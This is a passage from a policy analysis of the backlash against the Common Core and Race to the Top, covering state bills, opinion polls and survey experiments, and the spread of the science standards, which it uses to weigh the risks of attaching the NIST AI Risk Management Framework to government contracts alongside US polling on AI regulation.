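*The Common Core State Standards Initiative* (LaVenia, Cohen-Vogel and Lang, 2015), an event history analysis of the adoptions, points to two influences. States were more likely to adopt if they had already passed standards-based reforms, and if they belonged to national policy networks, through which officials in different states exchange ideas. Both influences fit the choice view, since they suggest that states adopted the Common Core because it continued what they were already doing.

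The federal money may still have mattered despite this result. Event history analysis compares states with one another, so it can show which states were more inclined to adopt the standards, but it is poorly suited to measuring the effect of an offer made to all of them at once.

Studies of other policies in the package find a similar pattern. *Teacher Evaluation Reform* (2018) finds that Race to the Top clearly played a role in the spread of new evaluation laws, but that the most consistent predictor was whether a large school district in the state had already made the change. *Race to the top and the diffusion of state education intervention policy* (2022), which covers laws from 1989 to 2019 for overhauling failing schools, finds some evidence that the competition influenced states and stronger evidence that states copied one another. Federal money seems to have sped up policies that were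 already spreading in other ways.

Philanthropy was one of those channels. The Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation gave more than $200 million to support the Common Core, much of it through state and local groups that campaigned for adoption, according to *Parallel Play in the Education Sandbox* (McGuinn and Supovitz, 2016). *Smart Money*, a study of philanthropic and federal funding for the standards, gives one argument for them, that states with common standards could share the costs of tests, teacher training and teaching materials. A state could save money this way whether or not it won a federal grant.

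The foundation's spending makes the federal effect even harder to estimate. It reached the states in the same years as Race to the Top, and the education department worked with the foundation and others to publicise the competition and support applicants. A state official in 2010 might have received a federal application form, Gates-funded advice on how to complete it and a Gates-funded visit from an advocacy group. Membership of a policy network may partly reflect this support, so apparently voluntary learning between states could include some private persuasion.

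### The bills against the Common Core

Jochim and Lavery studied what state legislatures did next, using National Conference of State Legislatures records of all 785 bills that dealt with the Common Core from 2011 to September 2014. They classed a bill as negative if it would slow or stop the standards, order a review of them or declare opposition to them, and as positive if it supported the standards or helped put them into effect. They found that 238 bills, or 30%, were negative.

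The total number of bills on the Common Core rose from 45 in 2011 to 385 in the first nine months of 2014, and the number of negative bills grew eightfold between 2012 and 2014. Legislators introduced 22 negative bills in Tennessee and 19 in Louisiana, far more than in any other state, but neither state had revoked the standards by 2015. Indiana had revoked them, though its number of negative bills was about average. Bill counts therefore measure legislators' complaints rather than changes in policy.

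A bill to review the standards is not necessarily an attempt to reverse them, so 238 is an upper limit on the number of bills that count as backlash. In an undergraduate thesis, *Diffusion of Revocation*, Napier (2014) counted only bills that formally condemned the standards or would have revoked them, and found 57 in 26 states from 2011 to 2013. Jochim and Lavery drew on Napier's data for those years, but the two codings sometimes differ. For example, Napier dates Wyoming's first negative bill to January 2012, while Jochim and Lavery date it to 2014.

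The issues raised in negative bills changed between 2011 and 2014. Jochim and Lavery checked each negative bill for eight issues: local control, legislative oversight, testing, accountability, costs, privacy, parents' involvement and technology. In 2011 local control and oversight dominated, and nearly half of the negative bills gave no specific reason. By 2014 fewer than 8% lacked one, and testing, accountability, pupils' privacy and technology, none of which had come up in 2011, had become significant issues. Teacher evaluation had no separate category, but Jochim and Lavery consider it a major reason why teachers' unions and other Democratic groups turned against the standards.

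### How partisan the opposition was

On the average negative bill, 85% of the sponsors were Republicans. On the average positive bill, 51% were, close to the Republican share of state legislative seats in those years. The Republican share of sponsors was highest on negative bills that concerned local control (92%) or gave no specific reason (91%). It was lower on those about testing and costs (both about 72%) and lowest on those about accountability (61%).

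Jochim and Lavery conclude that opposition spread to Democrats as new issues arose. The yearly figures only partly support this. Republicans made up 90% of sponsors on the average negative bill in 2011, 98% in 2012, 73% in 2013 and 88% in 2014. The Democratic share was only slightly larger in 2014 than in 2011, although it applied to many more bills. The sponsors' party also depended on which party held the seats. Democrats sponsored most of the bills on both sides in New York and New Jersey, as Republicans did in Utah and Wisconsin.

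To separate these influences, Jochim and Lavery ran their own event history analysis of negative bills, with one observation per state per year. They included the governor's party, the Republican share of each chamber, whether one party controlled the legislature, how much attention the legislature paid to the standards, and whether it had overseen their adoption. Partisanship had no clear relationship with negative bills. Time was the best predictor, with negative bills more likely in later years.

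Napier found that partisanship did matter. In a given month, the odds of a negative bill were nearly four times as high under a Republican legislature as under any other, after controlling for differences between states such as education levels and whether the legislature was sitting. Differences in what the studies counted may explain much of the disagreement. Napier counted only condemnation and repeal, which appealed mainly to Republicans, while Jochim and Lavery included reviews and delays, which Democrats could also support. Jochim and Lavery's statistical model also contained several overlapping measures of party strength and at most 200 observations, one for each state in each of four years. It could easily have missed a real partisan effect, so their finding is not good evidence that party did not matter.

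Time is also an unsatisfying explanation unless we know what changed over those years. Jochim and Lavery take it to stand for implementation, with more people finding something to dislike as the standards reached classrooms and were tied to tests and evaluations. That fits the change in the bills' subjects. But over the same years, conservative broadcasters campaigned against the standards, and the Republican National Committee condemned them in 2013 as an "inappropriate overreach". Comparing states that introduced the new tests in different years could help separate implementation from national politics, but Jochim and Lavery did not include those dates in their analysis.

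### How state boards postponed the conflict

Most of the legislators who introduced these bills had never voted on the standards. According to Jochim and Lavery, legislatures directed, reviewed or approved the adoption in only seven states: Idaho, Illinois, Kentucky, Maine, Nevada, Oklahoma and Washington. The state schools chief decided in four others, and everywhere else the decision went through a state board of education. Governors or other officials appoint most board members in 36 states, so boards face less electoral pressure than legislatures.

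Jochim and Lavery argue that this only delayed the fight. A board could adopt the text, but implementing it required money for tests, new rules for evaluating teachers and decisions about pupils' data, many of which involved legislators again. This gave opponents who had missed the board meeting a second chance to fight the standards. By September 2014, legislators in 42 states had introduced at least one bill against the Common Core.

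Their list of those states allows a rough check. Three of the seven states where the legislature took part (Idaho, Maine and Nevada) had seen no negative bill, compared with only four of the other 38 that adopted the standards in full. A gap of this size in favour of legislatures would arise by chance about 6% of the time, so it is only suggestive. Napier's regressions show a similar pattern. The odds of a negative bill in a given month were less than half as high where at least half of the adopting body's members were elected. On the choice view, appointed boards' careful decisions should have lasted better than they did.

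McGuinn and Supovitz's interviews show how the delay worked. Erin Tuttle, who later co-founded the campaign group Hoosiers Against the Common Core, learned of Indiana's adoption only when her son's Catholic school changed its teaching. She took her concerns to a state legislator, who she recalls had not heard of the adoption either. Even a vote in the legislature does little to build consent if hardly anyone notices it. Oklahoma's legislature had taken part in the adoption, but the campaigner Jenni White came across the standards while researching a tax proposal. White believed the legislators had not understood what they were enacting and simply wanted the federal money.

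Supporters made the problem worse by saying little in public. McGuinn and Supovitz found that the standards' backers first worked on persuading governors and officials, then on preparing teachers, and turned to the public only after opponents had begun to define the issue. The leader of one supportive group said there was a "massive underinvestment" in advocacy from 2010 to 2012. Many officials who had signed up later left office, and their successors had no stake in defending the decision. Critics on the left and right came to see the quick, quiet adoption as a deception.

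### Opponents with separate reasons

Conservatives were the first to organise against the Common Core. McGuinn and Supovitz describe how Tea Party activists, who wanted a much smaller federal government, treated it as a federal takeover of schools, and how some called it "Obamacore". Others on the right feared that Washington would collect data on individual children. The left organised later, around teachers' groups such as the Badass Teachers Association, founded in 2013. Critics on the left mainly objected that states would use the new tests to judge teachers, that companies would profit from selling tests and textbooks, and that the reforms ignored poverty.

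The two sides shared some objections, especially to standardised testing and a single approach for every school, but they rarely worked together. McGuinn and Supovitz compare them to small children who play side by side in a sandbox but not with each other. An analysis of Twitter posts about the Common Core from September 2013 to February 2014 found separate communities of supporters, opponents within education and opponents outside it. Tuttle's group in Indiana had no help from teachers' unions. White recalled that Oklahoma's unions were neutral, in favour of the standards or more worried about the tests.

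In Indiana the two sides did briefly cooperate. The Republican governor, Mike Pence, and the Democratic schools superintendent, Glenda Ritz, both worked to replace the standards, and in 2014 Indiana became the first state to drop them. Pence and Ritz then went back to fighting over school grading, teacher evaluation and charter schools. McGuinn and Supovitz argue that such an alliance can block a policy but cannot agree on what should replace it, which helps explain why some repeals changed little.

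Opposition from two directions is also hard to appease. Postponing teacher evaluation would have addressed the unions' main complaint but not the objections to federal involvement, and removing the federal incentives would have left the tests in place.

### The incentive or the reforms that came with it

None of these studies directly tests whether federal money caused the backlash. Jochim and Lavery's model has no measure of grants or waivers. Napier's model includes each state's Race to the Top score, and Napier concludes that the score had almost no effect. That understates the effect, because the estimate is for a single point on a 500-point scale. It implies that a state scoring 100 points higher had about half the odds of a negative bill in a given month. States that did best in the competition saw less opposition, at least up to the end of 2013.

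Combining Jochim and Lavery's dates with the results of the competition gives a similar picture:

| First negative bill | States that won a grant | States that applied and lost | States that never applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 2012 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 2013 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 2014, to September | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| None by then | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Total | 18 | 28 | 4 |

By the end of 2012, legislators had introduced a negative bill in 43% of the states that lost the competition for federal grants but only 11% of those that won. This is the opposite of the pattern expected if taking federal money were itself the grievance. Perhaps the losers resented having changed their laws without receiving a grant. Winners also had a reason to keep quiet, because they could withdraw only 12.5% of a grant at the start and needed federal approval of detailed plans to receive the rest. By September 2014,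 however, legislators had introduced a negative bill in 17 of the 18 winning states, so any such restraint did not last.

The grants may have discouraged states from leaving even when they did not stop the complaints. Tennessee and Louisiana, which had the most negative bills, had both won grants. Jochim and Lavery list five states that had moved to replace the standards by May 2015, and only one of them, North Carolina, had won a grant. These numbers are small, and winning and losing states differed in many other ways, including their politics and how much they wanted the reforms.

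The four states that never applied for grants suggest that the grants alone don't explain the backlash. Legislators in Alaska and Texas introduced bills against the Common Core although neither state had adopted it or sought the money. Vermont and North Dakota adopted it without applying and had no negative bills. Because Alaska and Texas had accepted no grant terms, opposition there is easier to explain as a reaction to what the Common Core had come to represent nationally. The pressure view predicts this reaction once voters associate a standard with one party.

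Race to the Top probably helped create that association by putting the standards into a package that carried President Obama's name. Republican governors who had supported the standards, including Bobby Jindal, later turned against them. A federal endorsement without money might have had some of the same effect. McGuinn and Supovitz note that presidents often mobilise opponents of a policy by publicly supporting it.

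There is stronger evidence that the accompanying reforms provoked the backlash. The number of bills against the Common Core grew as the tests approached, several years after the main grants, and the bills increasingly dealt with testing, costs and accountability. By mid-2015 about half of the states had left the two testing groups, but 40 of the 45 states that had adopted the standards still had them. If opponents had mainly objected to common standards or to the way states had adopted them, at least as many states should have dropped the standards as left the testing groups.

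But the incentive and the package were linked. The education department would not consider an application that left out teachers or data, and its deadline gave states one summer to adopt the standards. Much of the speed and bundling therefore came from the grants, even if few people objected to the money itself. Much of this was avoidable. Jochim and Lavery argue that delaying the use of test results in decisions about teachers would have softened the reaction. The Gates Foundation called for such a delay in June 2014, after teachers' support had fallen. The education writer Frederick Hess, whom McGuinn and Supovitz cite, suggested starting with a few enthusiastic states and letting others join if the standards worked.

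A government that attaches the AI RMF to its contracts or grants faces the same choices. It could require the framework alone and give suppliers time to prepare, or it could add new audits, reporting duties and penalties with a single deadline. The state data suggest that the second approach is more likely to cause a backlash, whatever the size of the reward.

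## Opinion polls and survey experiments on the Common Core and on AI rules

Bills against the Common Core show what legislators and organised groups wanted, but most voters may have felt differently or not thought about the standards at all. Opinion polls are better evidence of whether the public supported the revolt. They also let us compare the Common Core with AI, because pollsters now regularly ask Americans how the government should regulate AI.

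### How support for the Common Core fell

Education Next, an American journal of education policy, surveys a national sample of adults every year, with extra teachers included so that it can report their views separately. It described the Common Core to respondents as reading and math standards that were shared across states and that states would use to hold schools accountable. It then asked whether they supported using the standards in their own state. Respondents could also say that they neither supported nor opposed this.

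The table shows the percentage in favour. The 2016 party figures leave out neutral answers, which raises the percentages.

| Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats | Teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 65 | 57 | 64 | 76 |
| 2014 | 53 | 43 | 63 | 46 |
| 2015 | 49 | 37 | 57 | 40 |
| 2016 | 42 | 39 (no neutrals) | 60 (no neutrals) | 41 |
| 2017 | 41 | 32 | 49 | 45 |
| 2018 | 45 | 38 | 52 | 43 |
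| 2019 | 50 | 46 | 52 | 44 |

When Education Next first asked about the Common Core in 2012, 63% were in favour and only 7% against, with almost no difference between the parties. Support fell most sharply between 2013 and 2014. Over that year, according to Education Next's *No Common Opinion on the Common Core*, opposition doubled from 13% to 26%, and nearly all the lost support was among Republicans. In 2014, 57% of moderate Republicans supported the standards, compared with only 23% of those who called themselves extremely conservative. Democrats turned against the standards later and less sharply.

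The gap between the parties reached 20 points in 2015. By 2019 it had narrowed to six points, the smallest since 2013, according to *Public Support Grows for Higher Teacher Pay and Expanded School Choice* (Henderson, Houston and colleagues, 2020). Republican support had risen by 14 points in two years. By then a Republican was president, Congress had banned the federal incentives and the argument had died down, any of which might help explain the recovery. Support fell back to 43% in 2021, but Education Next's *Hunger for Stability Quells Appetite for Change* found that enthusiasm for most education policies had fallen since the pandemic, so this drop probably had little to do with the Common Core.

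Teachers' support fell faster than any other group's, dropping 30 points in a single year, and it stayed in the 40s after the public's had begun to recover. Republican teachers were more hostile than Democratic ones, but support fell steeply in both groups. Union membership made no significant difference in 2018, according to Education Next's *Public Support Climbs for Teacher Pay, School Expenditures, Charter Schools, and Universal Vouchers* (2018). Teachers had to change their lessons and faced evaluation by the new tests, so their reaction fits the choice view, in which opposition depends on how much of a burden a standard puts on people. The public's reaction fits the pressure view better, because it followed party lines once the standards had become a national issue.

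Federal money alone is unlikely to have turned people against the standards, because support was still at 65% in 2013, three years after the Race to the Top competition and most of the adoptions. But many people had not noticed the standards by then. Even in 2014, only 43% of the public said they had heard of the Common Core, compared with 89% of teachers. People can't resent a grant condition on standards they have never heard of, so the delay does not show that they would have accepted the condition if they had known about it.

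### How much the wording mattered

Because so many respondents knew little about the Common Core, their answers depended heavily on how the question was worded. In 2014 the PDK/Gallup poll, run with an association of educators, found only 33% in favour, 20 points below Education Next's figure for the same year. To explain the gap, Texas Public Radio (2014) pointed to Education Next's phrase about holding schools accountable, an idea Americans tend to like and one that PDK/Gallup's question did not mention.

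Education Next tested this explanation the following year in *The 2015 EdNext Poll on School Reform* by removing the phrase for some respondents. Support was 49% with the phrase and 39% without it. Among teachers, support was slightly higher without it, at 44% rather than 40%, perhaps because the tests would be used to hold them accountable. An opinion piece from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank critical of national standards, describes another poll that tried several wordings. Education Next's version produced 52% support, while a plain question about approval produced 26%.

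No single figure therefore reliably measures how popular the Common Core was. The trend is more reliable, since Education Next kept its question wording largely the same from year to year.

### The experiment with the name

Education Next also ran an experiment to see how much the name itself mattered. It randomly assigned respondents to read either the usual question or the same question without the words "Common Core", which asked only about standards "that are the same across the states". Random assignment should have made the two groups alike in their politics and their experience of schools, so any difference in their answers, apart from sampling error, must come from the name.

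| Year | Support with the name (%) | Support without the name (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 53 | 68 | 15 |
| 2015 | 49 | 54 | 5 |
| 2016 | 42 | 56 | 14 |
| 2017 | 41 | 61 | 20 |
| 2018 | 45 | 61 | 16 |
| 2019 | 50 | 66 | 16 |
| 2021 | 43 | 59 | 16 |

Education Next had also asked the question with and without the Common Core name in 2012, when the name made almost no difference. Among people who took a side, 90% supported the Common Core and 92% supported the same idea without the name, according to figures the Cato Institute cites. The name got its bad reputation over the next two years.

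Education Next's *Ten-year Trends in Public Opinion From the EdNext Poll* reports that in 2016 respondents split evenly when the question used the name "Common Core", and two-thirds supported the standards when it didn't. Those percentages leave out neutral answers. With neutral answers included, as in the table, support was 42% with the name and 56% without it. Brookings' *Declining support for Common Core oversimplifies public opinion on common standards* gives the same figures.

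Naming the Common Core reduced support most among Republicans and made the parties disagree far more. In 2017, removing the name raised Republicans' support by 32 points, to 64%, and Democrats' by 12 points, to 61%. In 2014 and 2019, too, the parties gave almost identical answers when the question left the name out. Education Next's *The 2017 EdNext Poll on School Reform* (2017) suggests that the name's effect on support may be why many states kept the standards but stopped using the name.

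Support for unnamed standards fell by 14 points in the year to 2015, nearly closing the gap. Education Next suggested that the debate had become so prominent that people recognised the Common Core from its description. But the gap reopened the next year, and it is hard to see why people would have stopped recognising the description. The 2015 result is a reason not to treat general support for common standards as completely stable.

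The experiment shows that the name put people off, but not why. By 2014 the name could have brought to mind federal grants, new tests, teacher evaluation, President Obama or a child's confusing homework. The two groups may also have imagined different policies, since "the same standards" could mean something milder than the Common Core. To test whether the incentives caused the dislike, researchers could tell one group that states had received federal money for adopting the standards, tell another that states had adopted them without any, and compare the answers.

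In 2017, Education Next tested a political cue by telling half of its respondents that President Trump opposed the Common Core. Opposition rose by five points among Republicans and did not change significantly among Democrats. This effect is small compared with the 32-point effect of the Common Core name, although many Republicans must already have known Trump's position.

Answers to a more direct question suggest that the public had no strong objection to federal involvement in principle. In 2015, 43% thought that states should have the largest role in setting education standards, and 41% said the federal government should. By 2017 the federal figure had fallen to 36%. Although a large group objected to Washington's part in the Common Core, many other Americans would have let Washington set the standards itself.

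### Which beliefs went with opposition

In the 2014 PDK/Gallup poll, 40% of opponents of the Common Core said the federal government's initiation of the standards was "very important" to their view, and another 22% called it somewhat important. Brookings' *The complicated politics of national standards* points out that this belief was wrong, because state organisations had started the project. An article in Kappan, an education magazine, adds that federal grants, waivers and money for tests made the mistake easy to encourage.

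A California poll allows a better test because supporters and opponents answered questions about the same beliefs. The research centre Policy Analysis for California Education and the University of Southern California's Rossier School of Education surveyed 2,350 registered voters in August 2015. On average across four versions of the question, 29% opposed the standards and another 30% were neutral or unsure. The researchers estimated how each characteristic or belief changed the odds of opposition, holding the others constant.

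Republicans had 1.9 times the odds of Democrats of opposing the standards. For a voter who would otherwise have a 25% chance of opposing them, that means a chance of about 39%. Adjusting for whether voters approved of Obama's performance reduced the Republican figure to 1.3, while disapproval of Obama was associated with nearly double the odds. Much of the difference between the parties was therefore tied to opinions of the president, but this is a correlation, and disliking Obama may partly have been a sign of being a more committed Republican.

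Opposition to testing also predicted opposition to the standards, as did thinking that California's schools already had enough money. Voters who said they knew a lot about the Common Core had 2.5 times the odds of those who said they knew nothing. Some of what they knew was wrong. In the fullest version of the analysis, the beliefs about the standards compare as follows:

| Belief | Voters who held it | Odds of opposing the standards |
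|---|---|---|
| The standards limit teachers' creativity | 38% | 2.5 times as high |
| States may not add content of their own | 19% | 1.6 times as high |
| The standards require more testing | 37% | No clear difference |
| The federal government required adoption | 28% | No clear difference |
| The Obama administration developed the standards | 18% | No clear difference |

The belief about added content was mistaken, though the one about creativity is more a matter of opinion. Both concern how much freedom states and teachers would keep. Education Next found something similar in 2014, when it tested people who had heard of the Common Core on three facts about it. Supporters and opponents differed significantly on only one, whether local districts could still choose their own textbooks. They could, and 64% of supporters knew this, compared with 30% of opponents.

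It seems odd that so many opponents cited the federal government if believing in a federal requirement did not predict opposition. One explanation is that supporters held the belief too and did not mind. Another is that the belief affected people differently. Thinking that Obama's administration wrote the standards might have raised support among voters who admired him and lowered it among those who disliked him, and the two effects could cancel out in an average. PDK/Gallup also offered opponents the federal role as a reason, and people readily accept a respectable reason for a view they already hold.

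The evidence on parents is also mixed. If the pressure view is right, opposition should grow when families notice a change. In the 2015 Education Next poll, parents who said their district used the standards were more likely to report a bad effect on schools (53%) than a good one (28%). But many people did not know what their schools were using, and those who disliked the standards may have been more likely to find out. In California, parents of schoolchildren were no more likely to oppose the standards than voters without children.

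### What Americans want from AI rules

Americans are more likely to say that AI has too few rules than too many. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), at the University of Pennsylvania, surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026, and 65% said that the government had done too little to regulate AI. That included 77% of Democrats, 72% of independents and 53% of Republicans. The 24-point gap between the parties is slightly wider than the widest gap Education Next found on the Common Core, but on AI, unlike on the Common Core, majorities in both parties hold the same view.

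Some polls find no partisan gap. Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters in which 72% of both Democrats and Republicans supported mandatory safety tests before an AI system's release. More than 80% in each party wanted a guaranteed off switch. These numbers probably overstate how firm the support is, because few people would object to an off switch when nobody mentions its cost. Mentioning accountability raised support for the Common Core by ten points, and mentioning safety may well do the same for AI rules.

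Republicans and Democrats also share a general worry about AI. Pew's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026) found that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited. Republicans had been the more worried party since 2021. Pew's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 adults in February, found that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly, and that 71% expected AI to make their personal information less secure.

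### Trust in the government and in companies

The same Pew survey found that 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. Only 5% had "a great deal" or "quite a bit" of confidence in the government to do so, and 8% had that much confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly (Pew Research Center, 2026).

| Little or no confidence in | August 2024 | February 2026 |
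|---|---|---|
| The government, all adults | 62% | 67% |
| The government, Republicans | 70% | 61% |
| The government, Democrats | 54% | 74% |
| Companies, all adults | 59% | 59% |
| Companies, Republicans | 60% | 53% |
| Companies, Democrats | 59% | 65% |

Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) emphasises that the parties switched positions on trusting the government to regulate AI. Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden as president between the two surveys. The switch may have happened quickly, since in a separate Pew survey from March 2025, cited by The Next Web (2026), 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats had at least some trust in the US to regulate AI. People seem to judge federal AI regulation partly by who is president, much as opinions of Obama affected views of the Common Core.

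Low confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI is hard to interpret because people can lack it for opposite reasons. Some may expect the government to stifle a useful technology, others may expect it to let companies do as they like, and others may think that officials cannot keep up. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a Fox News poll from January in which only 36% were confident that the federal government could regulate AI properly, down from 39% in 2023. In the same poll, 59% thought that AI was moving too quickly. Together with Annenberg's result, these findings suggest that most doubters fear too little control, but the confidence questions alone do not establish it.

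Low trust could also hinder preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. A federal law that replaced state AI rules would leave regulation to a government that most people in both parties doubt. Democrats have particular reason to object while Trump is president. But people who distrust the federal government may trust their state legislature no more, so these figures are only indirect evidence about preemption.

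Distrust of companies is also a problem for a voluntary framework such as the AI RMF, because it lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept. Most Americans doubt that companies will use AI responsibly, so this is unlikely to reassure them.

### What the anger about AI concerns

Much of the public's anger about AI concerns problems that a risk management framework barely addresses. In another poll that RealClearPolling describes, 29% said their biggest concern about AI was higher electricity costs, 24% said blackouts and 21% said job losses. Six months before the November 2026 midterm elections, the Miami Herald described anxiety about work and protests against data centres, which people feared would raise their energy bills.

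The Miami Herald reported that politicians at every level, from President Trump to township supervisors, were dealing with changing public opinion on AI. None of these worries is about the government regulating AI too heavily.

### Whether the public could turn against an AI framework

Most Americans want stronger AI rules, and 65% say the government has done too little on AI, so they seem unlikely to revolt against a framework for being too strict. The Common Core is a reason for some caution, because public support for it fell from 65% in 2013 to 53% a year later.

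In 2014, 68% still supported the idea of common standards, but only 53% supported the Common Core. People could likewise continue to favour regulating AI while turning against a particular programme. A pollster could look for early signs of this by adapting Education Next's experiment to AI. Half the respondents would read about a rule requiring government suppliers to follow "the NIST AI Risk Management Framework", and the other half would read about a rule requiring the same practices, without the framework's name.

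The AI RMF would have to become much better known before its name could put many people off. A mass reaction would most likely come through party politics. If a Democratic president made the framework a condition of federal contracts, Republicans might come to distrust it, as Democrats came to distrust federal AI regulation under Trump. But 53% of Republicans want more regulation, which would make a revolt against strictness harder to organise than one against the Common Core.

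Complaints that the framework is too weak are more likely, and they could also lead to repeal. If a firm used a safe harbour to defeat a sympathetic victim's lawsuit, people who want stricter rules would have good reason to campaign against the safe harbour.

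## Case comparisons: science and history standards, cybersecurity and green building

The Common Core acquired federal grants, new tests and partisan enemies within a few years, so studying it alone cannot fully separate their effects. Four other voluntary standards had different combinations of these factors. The Next Generation Science Standards had no federal money behind them. The Senate condemned a set of national history standards before the federal government had paid any state to use them. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework became binding on federal agencies but stayed voluntary for private companies. Many governments required LEED, a private rating for green buildings, in their own construction projects.

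### Science standards without federal money

The Next Generation Science Standards set out what pupils should learn in science from kindergarten through high school, with more emphasis on investigation and engineering than earlier standards. Teams from 26 states developed them with Achieve, a Washington research and advocacy group, and the final text came out in April 2013. The National Academies, whose research council wrote the underlying framework, name the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a private foundation, as the main funder. As with the Common Core, states took part from the start and no law required adoption. The main difference is that no federal programme rewarded states for adopting the science standards.

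Only eight states and the District of Columbia had adopted the standards nine months after their release, according to *Common Science Standards Slow to Catch On in States* (Loewus, 2014). All eight were among the 26 states that had helped develop the standards and promised to consider them seriously. By January 2015, 21 months after the release, 12 states and the District had adopted them. The Common Core had reached 43 states and the District in about seven months.

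Stephen Pruitt, a senior vice president at Achieve, told Loewus that the lack of federal incentives was one reason for the slow pace. Other reasons were that Minnesota law fixed the years in which the state could revise its standards and that North Carolina had only just introduced its own new science standards. Education Week also reported in May 2015 that many states were not considering new science standards because they were too busy training teachers for the Common Core, preparing for its tests and dealing with the political reaction to it.

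This makes the science standards an imperfect control. The Common Core affected their adoption too, by using up officials' time and probably making them wary of anything similar. Workload is unlikely to explain the whole difference, though, since the Common Core was a larger undertaking and states still adopted it quickly. The comparison supports the view that the Race to the Top deadline made states move faster, but it doesn't show by how much.

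The science standards eventually spread to almost every state. *An Event History Analysis of the Policy Adoption of the Next Generation Science Standards*, a 2025 study in the journal *Educational Policy*, found that by 2019, 20 states had adopted them in full and 24 had written their own standards based on them. It found no state that had adopted and later dropped them. *School, District, and State Implementation of the Next Generation Science Standards*, a 2022 blog post from the National Science Teaching Association, gives a total of 48 states by that September, a looser count of states whose standards draw on the underlying framework. Still, it suggests that federal money did more to speed up the Common Core's spread than to extend its eventual reach. Common science standards reached a similar number of states without grants, but they took most of a decade and many states rewrote the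 text.

### Disputes over climate and evolution

Observers at the time disagreed about how controversial the science standards were. In 2013 The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, wrote that they were causing as much controversy as the Common Core, and described a backlash in Kentucky over evolution and climate change. A few months later Michael Petrilli of the Thomas B. Fordham Institute, a think tank that supported the Common Core and criticised the science standards, told Loewus that it was "surprising how little noise there's been". He added that opposition to the Common Core had also come late, so a revolt might follow once more states began using the science standards.

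Wyoming came closest to a Common Core-style backlash against the Next Generation Science Standards. In March 2014 its legislature passed a budget with a footnote that barred education officials from spending money on "any review or adoption" of the standards, according to the National Center for Science Education's *Wyoming blocks NGSS over climate*. Matt Teeters, the Republican representative who proposed the footnote, complained that the standards treated global warming as settled science. Wyoming mines more coal than any other state. In Wyoming Public Media's *Taking A Look At Wyoming Science Standards, Then And Now*, Chris Rothfuss, a state senator who supported the standards, recalled another reason, a general worry among lawmakers that the federal government was trying to tell the state what to teach. No federal money was involved, so the worry had probably carried over from the Common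 Core.

The ban lasted about a year. The Wyoming Legislature's *Enrolled Act No. 66* (2015) repealed it and told the state board to examine any proposed science standards independently. A task force of parents, teachers and scientists then wrote a Wyoming version, which does not state that humans cause climate change. The task force also reversed an example of how more greenhouse gas warms the planet, so that it describes how less of the gas cools the planet and increases glacial ice. Sarah Konrad, a geologist on the task force, said that the new wording did not change the science. The physics is the same, but a pupil who learned only this example would not learn whether temperatures are now rising or falling.

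In West Virginia the dispute took place within the state board of education. Loewus (2015), in *W.Va, Wyo. Debate Climate-Change Mentions in Science Standards*, reports that a board member, Wade Linger, had the phrase "rise in global temperatures" changed to "rise and fall". The board adopted the edited standards in December 2014, and many of the state's science teachers did not notice the edits. After scientists and educators protested, the board voted in January to restore the original wording and ask for comments again. Loewus (2015), in *West Virginia Amends Science Standards, Again, to Reflect Doubt on Climate Change*, reports that the board received more than 7,000 comments, nearly 6,500 of which favoured the original text. The board still adopted an amended version in April, by six votes to two. Two seats on the board had changed since January, which seems to have affected the outcome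 more than the comments did.

Opponents in other states had different objections. South Carolina's legislature blocked the standards, and state officials explained that the Fordham Institute had given the state's existing standards an A-minus and the new ones a C. In Kansas, parents and a group called Citizens for Objective Public Education sued on religious grounds, arguing that the standards taught children to explain the origin of life without God. A federal appeals court upheld the case's dismissal in 2016 because the plaintiffs had not shown that the standards injured them, according to Justia's summary of *COPE v. KS State Board of Education* (2016). The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, as Walsh (2016) reported in *U.S. Supreme Court Won't Hear Religious Argument Against Science Standards*.

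Only the Kansas lawsuit clearly counts as backlash, because Wyoming and South Carolina blocked the standards before adopting them and West Virginia's board edited them. The largest energy companies did not lead the opposition. Chevron and ExxonMobil publicly endorsed the standards, much as business groups had endorsed the Common Core.

*Decoding Sentiment Signals* (2025) compares the two sets of standards over a longer period, using almost two million Twitter posts from 2011 to 2023. Politically motivated attacks from many kinds of people and organisations shaped the discussion of the Common Core. Posts about the science standards came mostly from science educators and were much more uniform. Twitter users are not typical voters, but the data cover the ten years after the standards appeared, long enough to have captured the late revolt that Petrilli thought possible.

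Fights about evolution and climate also happen without a national standard. Florida never adopted the science standards, but *Florida's 'Anti-Ideology' Science Standards Downplay Evolution, Climate Change* (Blad, 2026) reported in November that teachers were objecting to the state's own new draft because it barely mentioned either subject. By December officials had put evolution back, but not climate change, according to the National Center for Science Education's *Evolution but not climate change added to Florida's proposed science standards*. The Wyoming and West Virginia disputes might therefore have occurred in some form even if each state had written its science standards alone.

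### Why the science standards stayed quieter

The event history analysis followed 49 states from 2010 to 2019, leaving out Nebraska because its legislators have no party labels. It tested whether a state's politics, income, unemployment, science workforce, use of the Common Core or neighbours' decisions predicted adoption, and none did. A party difference appeared when the researchers separated full adoption from adoption of an adapted version. Each extra percentage point of Republican seats in the legislature was associated with a 3.5% lower rate of full adoption and a 4.9% higher rate of adopting an adapted version. These figures imply that, in any given year, a state with 20 points more Republican seats than an otherwise similar state would be about half as likely to adopt the standards in full and about 2.6 times as likely to adopt its own version.

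The researchers split the outcome only after their first test found nothing, so the party result is a hypothesis that still needs independent testing. The timing fits, since most full adoptions came by 2015, while 19 of the adapted versions came between 2016 and 2019, when common standards were unpopular with Republicans. An adapted version let a state drop both a disputed passage and the national label. Nobody has systematically compared the adapted texts with the original, so it isn't clear how much most states changed.

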